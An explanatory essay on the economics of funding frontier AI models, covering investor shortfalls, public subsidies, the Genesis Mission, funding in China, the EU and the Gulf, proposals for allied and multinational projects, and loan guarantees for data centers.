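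Some of this money pays for ordinary cloud computing, so the total overstates what is available for AI. But the big technology companies showed little sign of being short of funds in 2026. Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of the financing for OpenAI's Ohio lease, a role that governments often play in large projects. Anthropic had just raised $117.6 billion in a single month.

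Investors could still lose confidence, as some did in OpenAI. If they all did so at once, developers would ask the government for a rescue, perhaps even a takeover. That would differ from models becoming too expensive, because investors would have the money but be unwilling to risk it.

If costs kept growing 2.5 times a year, the state could afford the next model for only a short time after investors no longer could. A training run would cost about $375 billion in 2032 and need a campus worth some $5.5 trillion, roughly three quarters of what the US government spends in a year. Doubling all the money available would make it last about nine months longer (log 2 / log 2.5 years). After that, costs would have to grow more slowly, whoever paid.

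### What security is worth

A company invests according to what it expects to earn, but a country can gain from a model in ways that earn the company nothing. If a model helps utilities fix flaws in the software that runs the power grid, people who never paid for the model are safer. Economists call this an external benefit. Investors leave it out when they calculate net present value, so they will sometimes decline to fund a model that would make the country better off.

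To get a model built, a government has to pay at least the investors' shortfall, and it should pay no more than the external benefit. In the starting case of the earlier example, the $20 billion model has a shortfall of $0.15 billion. If the model would also bring the country $5 billion in security benefits, a public payment of slightly more than $0.15 billion is enough to persuade investors to fund the rest. A government that paid the full $20 billion would be covering $19.85 billion that customers would have paid anyway. With a strong rival in the second year, the shortfall rises to $2.42 billion, which is still worth paying. If the shortfall exceeded $5 billion, the government should not fund the model.

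Investors will fund a profitable model without public money, so even an enormous external benefit does not justify a government payment. Full public funding makes sense when a product has no private customers, as with the atomic bomb. Frontier models have substantial private demand, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

In practice, officials don't know the shortfall. The developer knows it better and has a reason to exaggerate it, even if it would build the model at a loss to keep up with competitors.

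Officials can also create the shortfall. Suppose they decided the model in the example was too dangerous to sell widely, and the developer lost half its profits as a result. The shortfall would rise from $0.15 billion to about $10.1 billion. Investors who saw this coming would refuse to fund the model, and a government that still wanted it would have to make up the difference. This seems more likely than rising costs to lead to public funding, because it takes only one decision by officials worried about security.

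The size of the security benefit depends on what kind of contest the country is in. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a web page about AI, which the administration prefers to call "super intelligence", promises economic and security rewards to whoever builds the largest "ecosystem". RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* disputes the common view in national security circles that the winner will be the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. It describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through national economies. If RAND is right, the next frontier model adds less to security than its developer would claim, and public money would do more good helping hospitals, factories and the armed forces use the models they can already buy.

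If an American subsidy leads China to spend more, both countries may pay a great deal and end up with the same lead or lag as before. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, which is a negative externality. Companies have some commercial reason to limit that danger, but how much depends on their customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that users' demand for safety and security may vary with a company's commercial strategy.

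### What the state could afford

Advocates of public funding often point to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service report, compares the cost of the two projects with federal spending on energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s.

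The table compares its figures with the big technology companies' spending. The sums in 2026 money use a gross domestic product (GDP), or yearly national output, of about $32 trillion. That figure follows from *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026), which puts the 2026 federal deficit at 6.2% of GDP.

| Program | Share of GDP in peak year | Share of federal spending in peak year | Same share of GDP in 2026 |
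|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 1.0% | $130 billion |
| Apollo | 0.4% | 2.2% | $130 billion |
| Federal energy research | 0.1% | 0.5% | $32 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | 2.3% | (equal to about 10%) | $730 billion |

The Manhattan Project took a smaller share of the federal budget than Apollo because the wartime government was spending about 40% of GDP. Four companies now spend more than five times as large a share of GDP as either project did at its peak. This comparison overstates their spending on AI in the United States a little, since they build some of their data centers abroad and use them for much more than AI. Even if only half the money went to AI in the United States, it would be nearly three times either project's peak share of GDP.

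The federal government could raise $130 billion for an AI project as large as Apollo at its peak. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that the government spent $6.8 trillion in the first eleven months of that fiscal year, a pace of about $7.4 trillion a year. The project would add less than 2% to annual spending and raise the deficit from 6.2% of GDP to about 6.6%. In October 2026 alone, the government borrowed more than twice the project's $130 billion, even after the Treasury adjusted for payments made early.

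But the government has little room for new commitments. *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* (Harring, 2026) reports that Social Security cost nearly $1.7 trillion, Medicare almost $1.1 trillion and net interest more than $1 trillion. Yields on long-term government bonds, the return that lenders demand, had reached 24-year highs, and the Treasury secretary wanted to cut the deficit to 3% of GDP. *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) quotes a budget watchdog's complaint that interest now costs more than defense. Congress could still fund one large project, particularly as defense spending. Replacing the four companies' $730 billion would be far harder, because it would increase the deficit by more than a third.

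Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose steeply and then fell steeply because each had a goal it could reach. A state that paid for frontier models would have to pay for a new and probably more expensive one every year or two. It might also struggle to control the cost. The Manhattan Project was first estimated to cost about $148 million but ended up costing $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. Congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project effectively gave it a blank check.

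Energy research is in some ways the closer parallel. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, so it could decide whether they were worth the price. Energy technology has to succeed with private buyers, so federal energy programs were exposed to the market. The government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to back large projects that industry would not fund. It closed in 1986 after energy prices fell, though environmental problems and political opposition also contributed.

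*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what a national project could train if the government spent 0.8% of GDP on it for three years. That share matches NASA's whole budget at its peak and came to $244 billion a year at the time of writing. The project could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Berg and Ho think electricity would be manageable, even though the project would draw more power than New York City uses on average.

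Most of the gain would come from combining computers that private companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho note that $244 billion a year was about what American companies were on course to spend on AI chips. By their estimate, putting the country's computers under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if the power supply grew no faster. A government that wanted a much larger model could therefore get further by making developers share their computers than by paying them. Private spending has since grown well beyond $244 billion a year, so federal money on that scale would now add proportionally less.

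### Why the state might not want to pay

A government can usually get access to a frontier model for less than it would cost to fund one. If a developer is going to build the model anyway, an agency that needs $1 billion worth of use can buy that use as an ordinary customer. Officials can also ask for access. According to the Federation of American Scientists, under a 2026 executive order the government asks developers to make some advanced models available to it for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners, without funding their training in return. After the June export controls, Anthropic also promised to provide the government with compute.

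The government is also slower to pay for AI than to restrict it. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release, while federal agencies took about eight months to commit $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI for scientific research (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). A large project would need money from Congress, which in November was working toward a December 11 deadline just to keep the government funded. Developers release new models every few months, so they might build the model without federal money before Congress could approve any.

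The government lacks skilled technical staff, and the best AI researchers and most of the chips are in private companies. This makes a government laboratory unattractive, so a government that wants to direct the work would have to pay those companies to do it. But without technical staff, officials will struggle to tell whether a developer needs the money or what the public would get for it.

Politics mostly favors leaving the companies to pay for their own models. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September 2026 the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. That preference is stronger evidence against compulsion than against subsidies, because working with companies can include giving them money. Still, an administration that believes in private enterprise has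 an obvious reason not to spend $130 billion on companies that investors are eager to fund.

A crisis could change these preferences. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised a fictional president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American developer claimed to have reached it and asked for direct government support. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving developers access to classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. Participants also had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and afterwards they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.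 Because the exercise simulated an emergency, it is weak evidence of what officials would do in calmer times.

### What forecasters expected

The most careful attempt to quantify government involvement is *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report from a 2025 workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It gives the views of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public sector divisions of AI companies.

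The organizers asked about a system that would make research on AI algorithms ten times as fast. In principle, one could test this by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which was which. Participants had to assume that such a system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035 and estimate the chance that a government-led project would build it.

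Development counted as "government-led" only if the government decided whether and when to start or stop it and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. This would exclude a case where a president could halt a company's training run but never received the model, and a case where a law made companies hand over a copy of a model they had built independently.

In a three-hour workshop, participants gave their estimates separately, saw one another's reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and then gave final estimates. The average was 34%, with forecasters at 28% and policy experts at 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Each participant was 90% sure that a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information would put the probability within their interval.

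Participants also divided the total among five forms of government-led project. The last column of the table, on who would pay, is an inference because participants did not forecast it.

| Form | How it would work | Estimate | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | Government, companies or both |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system for the government | 9% | Mainly government |
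| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% | Government |
| Nationalization | Government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% | Investors at first, then government |
| Legal compulsion | Government forces one company to build the system | 3% | Depends on the terms of the order |

The 34% is therefore an estimate of how likely the government is to override the market, and the chance that taxpayers pay for most of the work is lower. One participant favored the consortium because it might need only coordination and no government money, which would spare Congress a vote on massive spending. Others thought officials would want to avoid picking a winner. The government would most clearly pay from start to finish if it used a contractor or a government laboratory, and those two forms add up to 13%.

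Participants gave reasons that match the doubts about the state's willingness to pay. Four expected the government to support private companies and let them lead. Four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan, and three expected officials to acquire a system only after someone had built it. However, three cited national security as a reason the government might lead, especially if China seemed close to catching up. If the government did lead, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would be in charge, partly because Congress is more willing to fund defense.

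The historical data covered 35 American innovations, which the organizers sorted into five overlapping groups. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 40% of general-purpose technologies such as the computer. It led only 23% of notable AI developments. A simple statistical model that treated all five groups as equally informative gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with an interval from 21% to 88%.

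Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing these figures. Those who named the group of projects that influenced them most often named the megaprojects, but that group has since lost more relevance than the others. The organizers defined a megaproject as one that cost more than 0.1% of GDP in the years it took place. They reasoned that only governments can easily afford such sums. In 2026 that threshold was about $32 billion. If companies spread the $500 billion cost of the Ohio campus over five years, they would spend about three times the threshold every year.

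The workshop has other limits. It had only eleven participants, some of whom the organizers found through their own professional networks. Participants' estimates barely changed after discussion. The evidence that this kind of group forecast works over a decade or more comes from two older studies. Several participants also doubted that officials would notice a tenfold gain in research speed, and expected them to care about later, more dramatic abilities. A government project to build the first superintelligence would not count toward the 34% if a private company had already built the research system.

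### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much more confident. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He had in mind AI that could make a decade of human progress on algorithms in less than a year, which is close to the workshop's tenfold speedup. Forecasters on Metaculus were far more skeptical. When the workshop's organizers checked the site in 2025, its forecast was a 13% chance that a government project would develop transformative AI.

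By early December 2026 his prediction had not come true, though it had one to two years left to do so. The government had become more involved. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that in October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members. But companies still decided which frontier models to train, and their investors and customers still paid for them.

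"Some form" could cover many arrangements. A generous reader could count the new force as the start of a government project, but the workshop's definition would require officials to take over decisions about training and acquire the result. Aschenbrenner could also be right at little cost to taxpayers if the government brought the leading developers into a consortium and their investors paid for it.

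## Grants, public computing and state programs

A government that pays for AI directly can give a developer a grant, provide publicly owned computers or have its own laboratory build the model. Investors still largely decide whether to fund a model that receives a grant, but they have no say when a government laboratory builds it. Governments have so far spent mainly on research and data centers, and much less on frontier models.

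### What direct spending does to the investment decision

A grant reduces the amount investors must put up, so each dollar paid at the start raises the net present value by a full dollar. A dollar of extra profit adds less because it arrives later. The $20 billion model in the earlier example needs a grant of less than 1% of its cost to break even.

The conditions attached to a grant can cancel out its value. Officials might require the developer to publish the finished model so that anyone can run it. Competitors could then sell the same model, and the grant would have to be larger to cover the profit the developer lost to them.

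Grants also go to developers that don't need them. If five developers each plan a $20 billion model and four will build theirs anyway, a grant of $1 billion to each costs taxpayers $5 billion and produces one additional model. Officials would rather pay only the fifth developer, but they can't easily tell which one it is.

A grant transfers part of two of the four market functions to the state, which supplies some of the money and loses it if the model fails. The state usually gets no share of the profits if the model succeeds. Investors still decide when to end funding, as long as they provide most of the money. Officials choose who gets the grant, but a developer they reject can still go to investors.

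Discounted time on a public computer works like a grant in kind. A developer that gets $3 billion worth of computing at half price saves $1.5 billion, provided it would have bought that much anyway. The state also takes on the risk that its chips will stand idle or go out of date. Because computing hours are limited, officials have to decide who gets them and can later give them to someone else. The state can therefore end support for a project that depends on the public computer, even if investors pay for the project's staff and data.

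Public computers rarely give one user enough time to train a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists American, British and European plans for national AI computing. Their main purpose is to serve many researchers. A training run that occupied a whole machine for 100 days would shut out all other users for more than a quarter of the year, which would be hard to justify to the universities waiting to use it.

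If the state runs the project itself, it performs all four functions. Switzerland's public universities did this on a small scale in 2025, when they used a national supercomputer to train Apertus, an open model well behind the frontier.

A state-run project can also look more profitable than it is. If officials discount the $20 billion model's profits at a government borrowing rate of 5%, the profits are worth $22.45 billion, so a model that private investors rejected appears to gain $2.45 billion. But the model is as risky as before. Lenders accept 5% because taxpayers will repay them even if the model fails.

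The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government may ignore a project's risk if it spreads the loss over so many taxpayers that none notices, and if the project's returns are unrelated to the rest of the economy. A $20 billion model roughly meets the first condition in the United States, where it would cost about $60 per person. It probably fails the second, because it is most likely to lose money in a general AI slump, when tax revenue would also be falling.

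### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the largest American program of this kind, on November 24, 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) directed the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers, cloud computing and federal scientific data in one platform. The platform is for training "scientific foundation models", large models specialized in fields such as biology or materials, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate it on at least one problem. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and it does not include building a competitor to ChatGPT or Claude.

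Trump's Genesis Mission order provided no money of its own because, as the legal research group LawAI notes, an executive order cannot create new funding. It made much of the work "subject to available appropriations", meaning money Congress has approved. According to *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025), White House officials said at the launch that the funds came from the tax and spending law of July 2025.

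The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), released on July 22, 2026, describes the more than $5 billion as "Federal commitments" by more than 15 agencies. The money is for research awards, datasets and facilities. Scientists will use it to train models on rare childhood cancers, search decades of NASA's space data and speed up the design of weapons components, among other things.

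At least part of the $5 billion is redirected science funding. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The mission's director, Darío Gil, rejects reports that his own office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

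The Energy Department's first awards were small. The department selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). It chose them under a $293 million call for proposals, an average of about $1 million each, although Skinner (2026) describes them as sharing up to $5 billion. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. More awards in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

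The table separates the main sums by how firm they were at the start of December 2026. The agency figures come from Skinner, FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) and Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). The two congressional figures come from Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

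| Sum | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $293 million | First Energy Department projects | Projects selected; department could still withdraw during negotiations |
| $159 million | Second-phase Energy Department projects | Awards announced in October |
| $400 million over four years | 20 automated laboratories that scientists program remotely | National Science Foundation award announced |
| $100 million | Datasets prepared for AI | Proposals due in November |
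| Over $200 million | Defense Department, fiscal 2026 | "On track" in July |
| Over $1.3 billion | Defense Department, fiscal 2027 | Planned |
| $1.2 billion | Energy Department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | Requested by the White House, rejected by both chambers |
| Up to $467.8 million | Genesis work in three Energy Department offices, fiscal 2027 | Senate draft, not law |

Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the mission. The Energy Department and its laboratories were working at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law. Gil told Wilkinson that the program was "limited by funding" and that he had no higher priority than persuading Congress.

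Even the full $5 billion is small next to what one developer spends on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI would spend $5 billion in 37 days and the Senate's $467.8 million in less than four days. Anthropic's short-term compute alone cost as much in the third quarter as agencies have promised Genesis over several years. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its long-term compute projection by $256 billion between February and July, about fifty times the government's commitment to Genesis.

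Companies are also giving to the state program. The Department of Energy (2026) reported in July that partners had promised more than $800 million in computing credits, access to models, expertise and some cash. Wilkinson puts the total at $2.5 billion by November, half as much as the federal agencies promised. These contributions may cost the companies much less than the reported totals. If a developer with costs like Anthropic's counts $1 billion of free use at its normal price, the computing costs it only about $150 million. The developer also introduces thousands of scientists to its product.

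Officials decide which scientific projects get Genesis money, and taxpayers lose it if the projects fail. But the program relies on frontier models that investors have already paid for, and officials have no say in whether developers build the next ones.

### China

China's government openly directs industry and pays for much of the country's AI infrastructure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts Chinese spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $100 billion in 2025. Bank of America analysts forecast a similar total, with up to $56 billion coming from government and about $24 billion from the large internet companies.

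The central government's biggest fund in this area is for semiconductors. Its third round, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A national AI fund created in early 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) to invest across the whole AI industry.

Chinese local governments invest directly in AI developers. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put 1.8 billion yuan, about $250 million, into Zhipu. Local funds commonly expect a company to open offices or do business in their area, so they are seeking jobs and tax revenue as well as shares. Cities also issue vouchers that cover part of a company's computing bill, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in 2025. Some provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips, which also helps the country's chipmakers.

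Most of the money behind the leading developers has been private. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its shopping and cloud businesses, and promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance, TikTok's creator, can also fund models from its profits. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose earnings paid for its early models. Moonshot and MiniMax raised money from venture investors and from the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu relied more on state investors, but its January 2026 share sale in Hong Kong raised about $560 million, more than twice what the three cities had invested in March 2025.

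The Chinese state supplies much of the money for chips and data centers and influences which chips companies use, but it has left model development to several competing private developers. It is less clear who would end funding. A city that used public money to attract a developer may keep funding it after commercial investors would have stopped, to protect jobs and officials' reputations. Beijing could also quickly start choosing the developers itself, since companies have little protection against its instructions.

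### The European Union

The European Union (EU) plans up to five AI "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000. Abecassis and colleagues expected the gigafactories' chips to be available by 2027.

Companies are supposed to pay most of the cost of the EU's planned gigafactories. EU funds cover up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the countries involved contribute at least as much. If a facility costs €4 billion and the EU and the national governments each pay 17%, they put in €0.68 billion each and companies pay the remaining €2.64 billion. Five such facilities would cost €20 billion over several years, less than half of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

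How much a public contribution helps the companies depends on what the public gets in return. If public bodies pay a third of the cost and take a third of the computing time, private partners pay full price for the rest, and the public contribution works like a large advance order. If public bodies take less time than they paid for, the difference is a grant.

Officials select the sites and the companies, so they perform part of the investors' second function. But private partners won't pay two thirds of the cost unless they expect enough customers, so they can still stop a project that officials want. Building a gigafactory also doesn't determine who trains a frontier model in it. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, raised its largest funding of 2025 from private investors, in a €1.7 billion round led by the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML.

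### The Gulf states

The Gulf states train some models, but their main role in frontier AI is as shareholders in American developers. MGX, an investment company Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Qatar's state fund bought into Anthropic in 2025. Saudi Arabia has focused more on infrastructure at home. Beaumont reports that its crown prince has committed to investing $1 trillion, largely from the country's oil and gas, to make it a center for AI data.

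These funds generally buy shares in the same rounds as private investors. In the autumn of 2026, investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading OpenAI's proposed funding round when the valuation dropped to $1.25 trillion. If state funds were behind the offer, they were bargaining like ordinary investors, since a government that wanted the next model at any price would have had no reason to hold out for the lower valuation.

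Gulf funds have aims besides financial returns. Gulf countries need American export licenses for advanced chips, and in 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in the United States alongside talks about chip exports and a giant data center campus in Abu Dhabi. A fund that hopes for chips and goodwill in Washington may accept a lower return. If such funds supply about a third of the money for the $20 billion model and accept 13% instead of 15%, the average cost of capital falls to about 14.3%. That is just enough for the model to break even, even though the funds neither chose it nor gave any orders.

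The developers can also turn these funds away. In 2024 Anthropic cited national security when it ruled out Saudi buyers for a stake being sold by the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, though it later accepted money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. The US government can block foreign investments that would give the investor control of a sensitive company. So a Gulf state can help keep a developer in business, but it would struggle to decide what the developer builds.

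### An allied project led by Washington

Governments could also pool their money. They have started with smaller research partnerships, such as a $1 billion one between the US Energy Department and Japan that GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* dates to June 2026. Two proposals go further and would have groups of countries build frontier models together.

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote his proposal in 2024 and published it online the following year. He suggests a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. The allies might include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would contribute money and resources the United States needs, such as chips, researchers and cheap electricity. Technology companies and large institutional investors would add private money.

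The partnership would start with a pilot in which members would promise to buy the next generation of chips, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would decide on a larger cluster every one to two years. Belfield expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Governments would probably borrow their share, and he thinks lenders might charge less interest if several countries carried the debt.

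Belfield would have the US government make the final decisions because he thinks voting or consensus would risk gridlock. Allies would have a right to be informed and consulted, and they could leave. He is less definite about who would own the finished model. Members might use it through a central service, or the partnership might transfer it to licensed companies and agencies in each country, with monitoring to prevent copying. He bases his plan for sharing the benefits on the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft whose partner countries get technology and subcontracts according to what they pay. He notes that the aircraft is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

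An ally's threat to leave would probably be weak, because once it had paid for chips in an American data center, it could not take its share home. Washington could also cut the ally off at short notice, as the Commerce Department did to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

In a later phase, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a fixed period. Private developers could still train models, but on older chips. This would almost completely override the market, since investors could help pay for frontier models but could no longer fund a competing developer at the frontier. Belfield calls it a major intervention and warns of the concentration of power, though he argues that rising costs are already concentrating power in a few companies.

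The partnership would have to wait for the next generation of chips, because other buyers would have ordered the current one while governments were still negotiating. Protecting the model from foreign spies would slow research further. Staff might have to work in windowless secure rooms, leave their phones outside and go through intrusive background checks, which Belfield expects would hurt recruitment. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria, and puts the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

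His argument from cost is weaker now than when he wrote it. He thought that investing hundreds of billions would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms, but four of them now invest more than $700 billion a year combined. The case for an allied project now depends more on security and on who controls the technology than on a shortage of private money.

### A multinational project without the superpowers

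Abecassis and colleagues propose a plan without American leadership for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing capacity but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that these countries now have to choose between falling behind and depending on American or Chinese models, which the supplier can withdraw. The export controls of June 2026 withdrew access in this way.

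Pooling among countries makes economic sense because training a model costs the same whether one country or ten will use it, while the cost of running it rises with use. Ten countries that split a $20 billion training bill equally would pay $2 billion each, whereas ten national projects of that size would cost $200 billion in total and produce ten similar models.

The blueprint's cost estimates look too low. It extends past trends to project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. It puts a 2026 run at $1.15 billion, although it also notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected such runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The final training run is also only part of the expense. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on research compute at a yearly rate almost three times the blueprint's estimate for a single run in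 2028. The blueprint acknowledges that its figures are not annual budgets and that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

The partnership's proponents hope that members can save money with new methods, as DeepSeek and Mistral did when they came close to the frontier while spending less. They also hope to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left long ago for American companies, and the partnership would have to match their pay. It would also have to buy American chips, so the US government could still obstruct it.

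Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive access and licensing rights in proportion, an idea taken from CERN, the European physics laboratory. The proposal would leave ownership of the model to the founding members, who could license it, run it centrally or release it to everyone. Licensing could bring in money for the next model. If the members released the model freely, countries that had paid nothing could use it too, so each government would have a reason to let the others pay.

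Governments would perform all four market functions within such a project. Investors could still fund American and Chinese developers outside it, but they would have less incentive to do so because those developers would face a competitor that doesn't need to make a profit.

A group of governments may also move too slowly to build a product that loses most of its value in two years. The authors want appointed leaders who can act without consulting every member on every decision, and concede that earlier collaborations would need significant changes to move fast enough. The members of ITER, a fusion reactor project that is one of their examples, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect to begin research operations in 2034.

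Member countries could also wait and use models that others release for free. According to the partnership proposal, some of these are only three months behind the best closed models, but their owners can attach restrictions, and security agencies may stop the release of the most capable ones. The partnership would then be insurance against a cutoff. If it cost $20 billion a year and a cutoff would cost members $400 billion, it would be worth paying for only if they thought the chance of a cutoff was above 5% a year and were confident that their own model would be good enough to replace the one they lost.

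## Loan guarantees and the expectation of rescue

A loan guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. Unlike a grant, which the government pays in full at once, a guarantee costs it almost nothing unless the borrower defaults. Officials can therefore use guarantees to get data centers built that Congress would not pay for directly. Lenders may also expect the government to rescue a borrower even when nobody has promised it will, and that expectation can make loans cheaper, as a guarantee does.

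### How a guarantee lowers the cost of a data center

Suppose a company wants to build a $100 billion data center. Lenders provide 60% of the money at 9% interest, and shareholders, who want a 20% return, provide the rest. After running costs and wear on the equipment, the data center has to earn $5.4 billion a year for the lenders and $8 billion for the shareholders, for a total capital cost of $13.4 billion a year.

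If the government guarantees the debt, lenders get their money back whether or not the data center succeeds, so they accept 5% interest. They will also lend more, say 80% of the cost, because they no longer need as much shareholders' money to absorb the first losses. Interest and the shareholders' return then come to $4 billion each, so capital costs $8 billion a year. Of the $5.4 billion saved a year, $2.4 billion comes from the lower rate on the first $60 billion of debt and $3 billion from replacing $20 billion of shareholders' money with cheaper loans.

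The guarantee turns a data center that would earn $10 billion a year from a bad investment into a good one, although the government has paid nothing toward construction.

US agencies must budget for the expected loss when they issue a guarantee. If default has a 20% chance and the government can recover half of the debt by selling the data center, the expected loss on $80 billion of debt is 20% × 50% × $80 billion, or $8 billion. This is an average, since taxpayers would lose $40 billion if the borrower defaulted and nothing otherwise. At the same 10% expected loss rate, the $5 billion that federal agencies committed to the Genesis Mission would have supported $50 billion of loans.

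### Where the saving comes from

Much of the saving from the guarantee comes from shifting risk that lenders used to charge for onto taxpayers, because the guarantee does not make the data center itself any less risky.

Part of it should also disappear because shareholders should demand a higher return as debt rises. If the data center loses $20 billion of its value, shareholders who put in $40 billion lose half their money, but shareholders who put in $20 billion lose all of it. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, leaving aside taxes and bankruptcy costs, the mix of debt and shares does not change the total cost of a project's capital. With 80% debt at 9%, shareholders would want 31%, which brings the total back to $13.4 billion.

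| | No guarantee | Guarantee, shareholders still accept 20% | Guarantee, shareholders want 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $60 billion at 9% | $80 billion at 5% | $80 billion at 5% |
| Shareholders' money | $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Yearly cost of capital | $13.4 billion | $8.0 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Taxpayers' expected loss | None | $8 billion | $8 billion |

In the last column, the company saves $3.2 billion a year because lenders charge four percentage points less interest on $80 billion. Over a five-year loan, that adds up to $16 billion, twice the expected loss. Lenders charge more than the expected loss because they would probably lose the money in a slump, when they could least afford it. A government's tax revenue also falls in a slump, but it can still borrow, so some of the difference may be a real gain.

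The assumption that the government would recover half of the debt may also be optimistic. A data center is most likely to default when demand for compute is weak and other owners are trying to sell, and by then its chips may be out of date. If the government recovered only a quarter, the expected loss would rise to $12 billion.

The government could charge the company for taking on the risk. A yearly fee of 2% of the debt would roughly cover the $8 billion over five years and still leave the company better off than without a guarantee. Private guarantors also want something in return. If Nvidia guarantees the financing for OpenAI's Ohio lease, as it was discussing in 2026, its shareholders will bear the risk in the hope of selling more chips.

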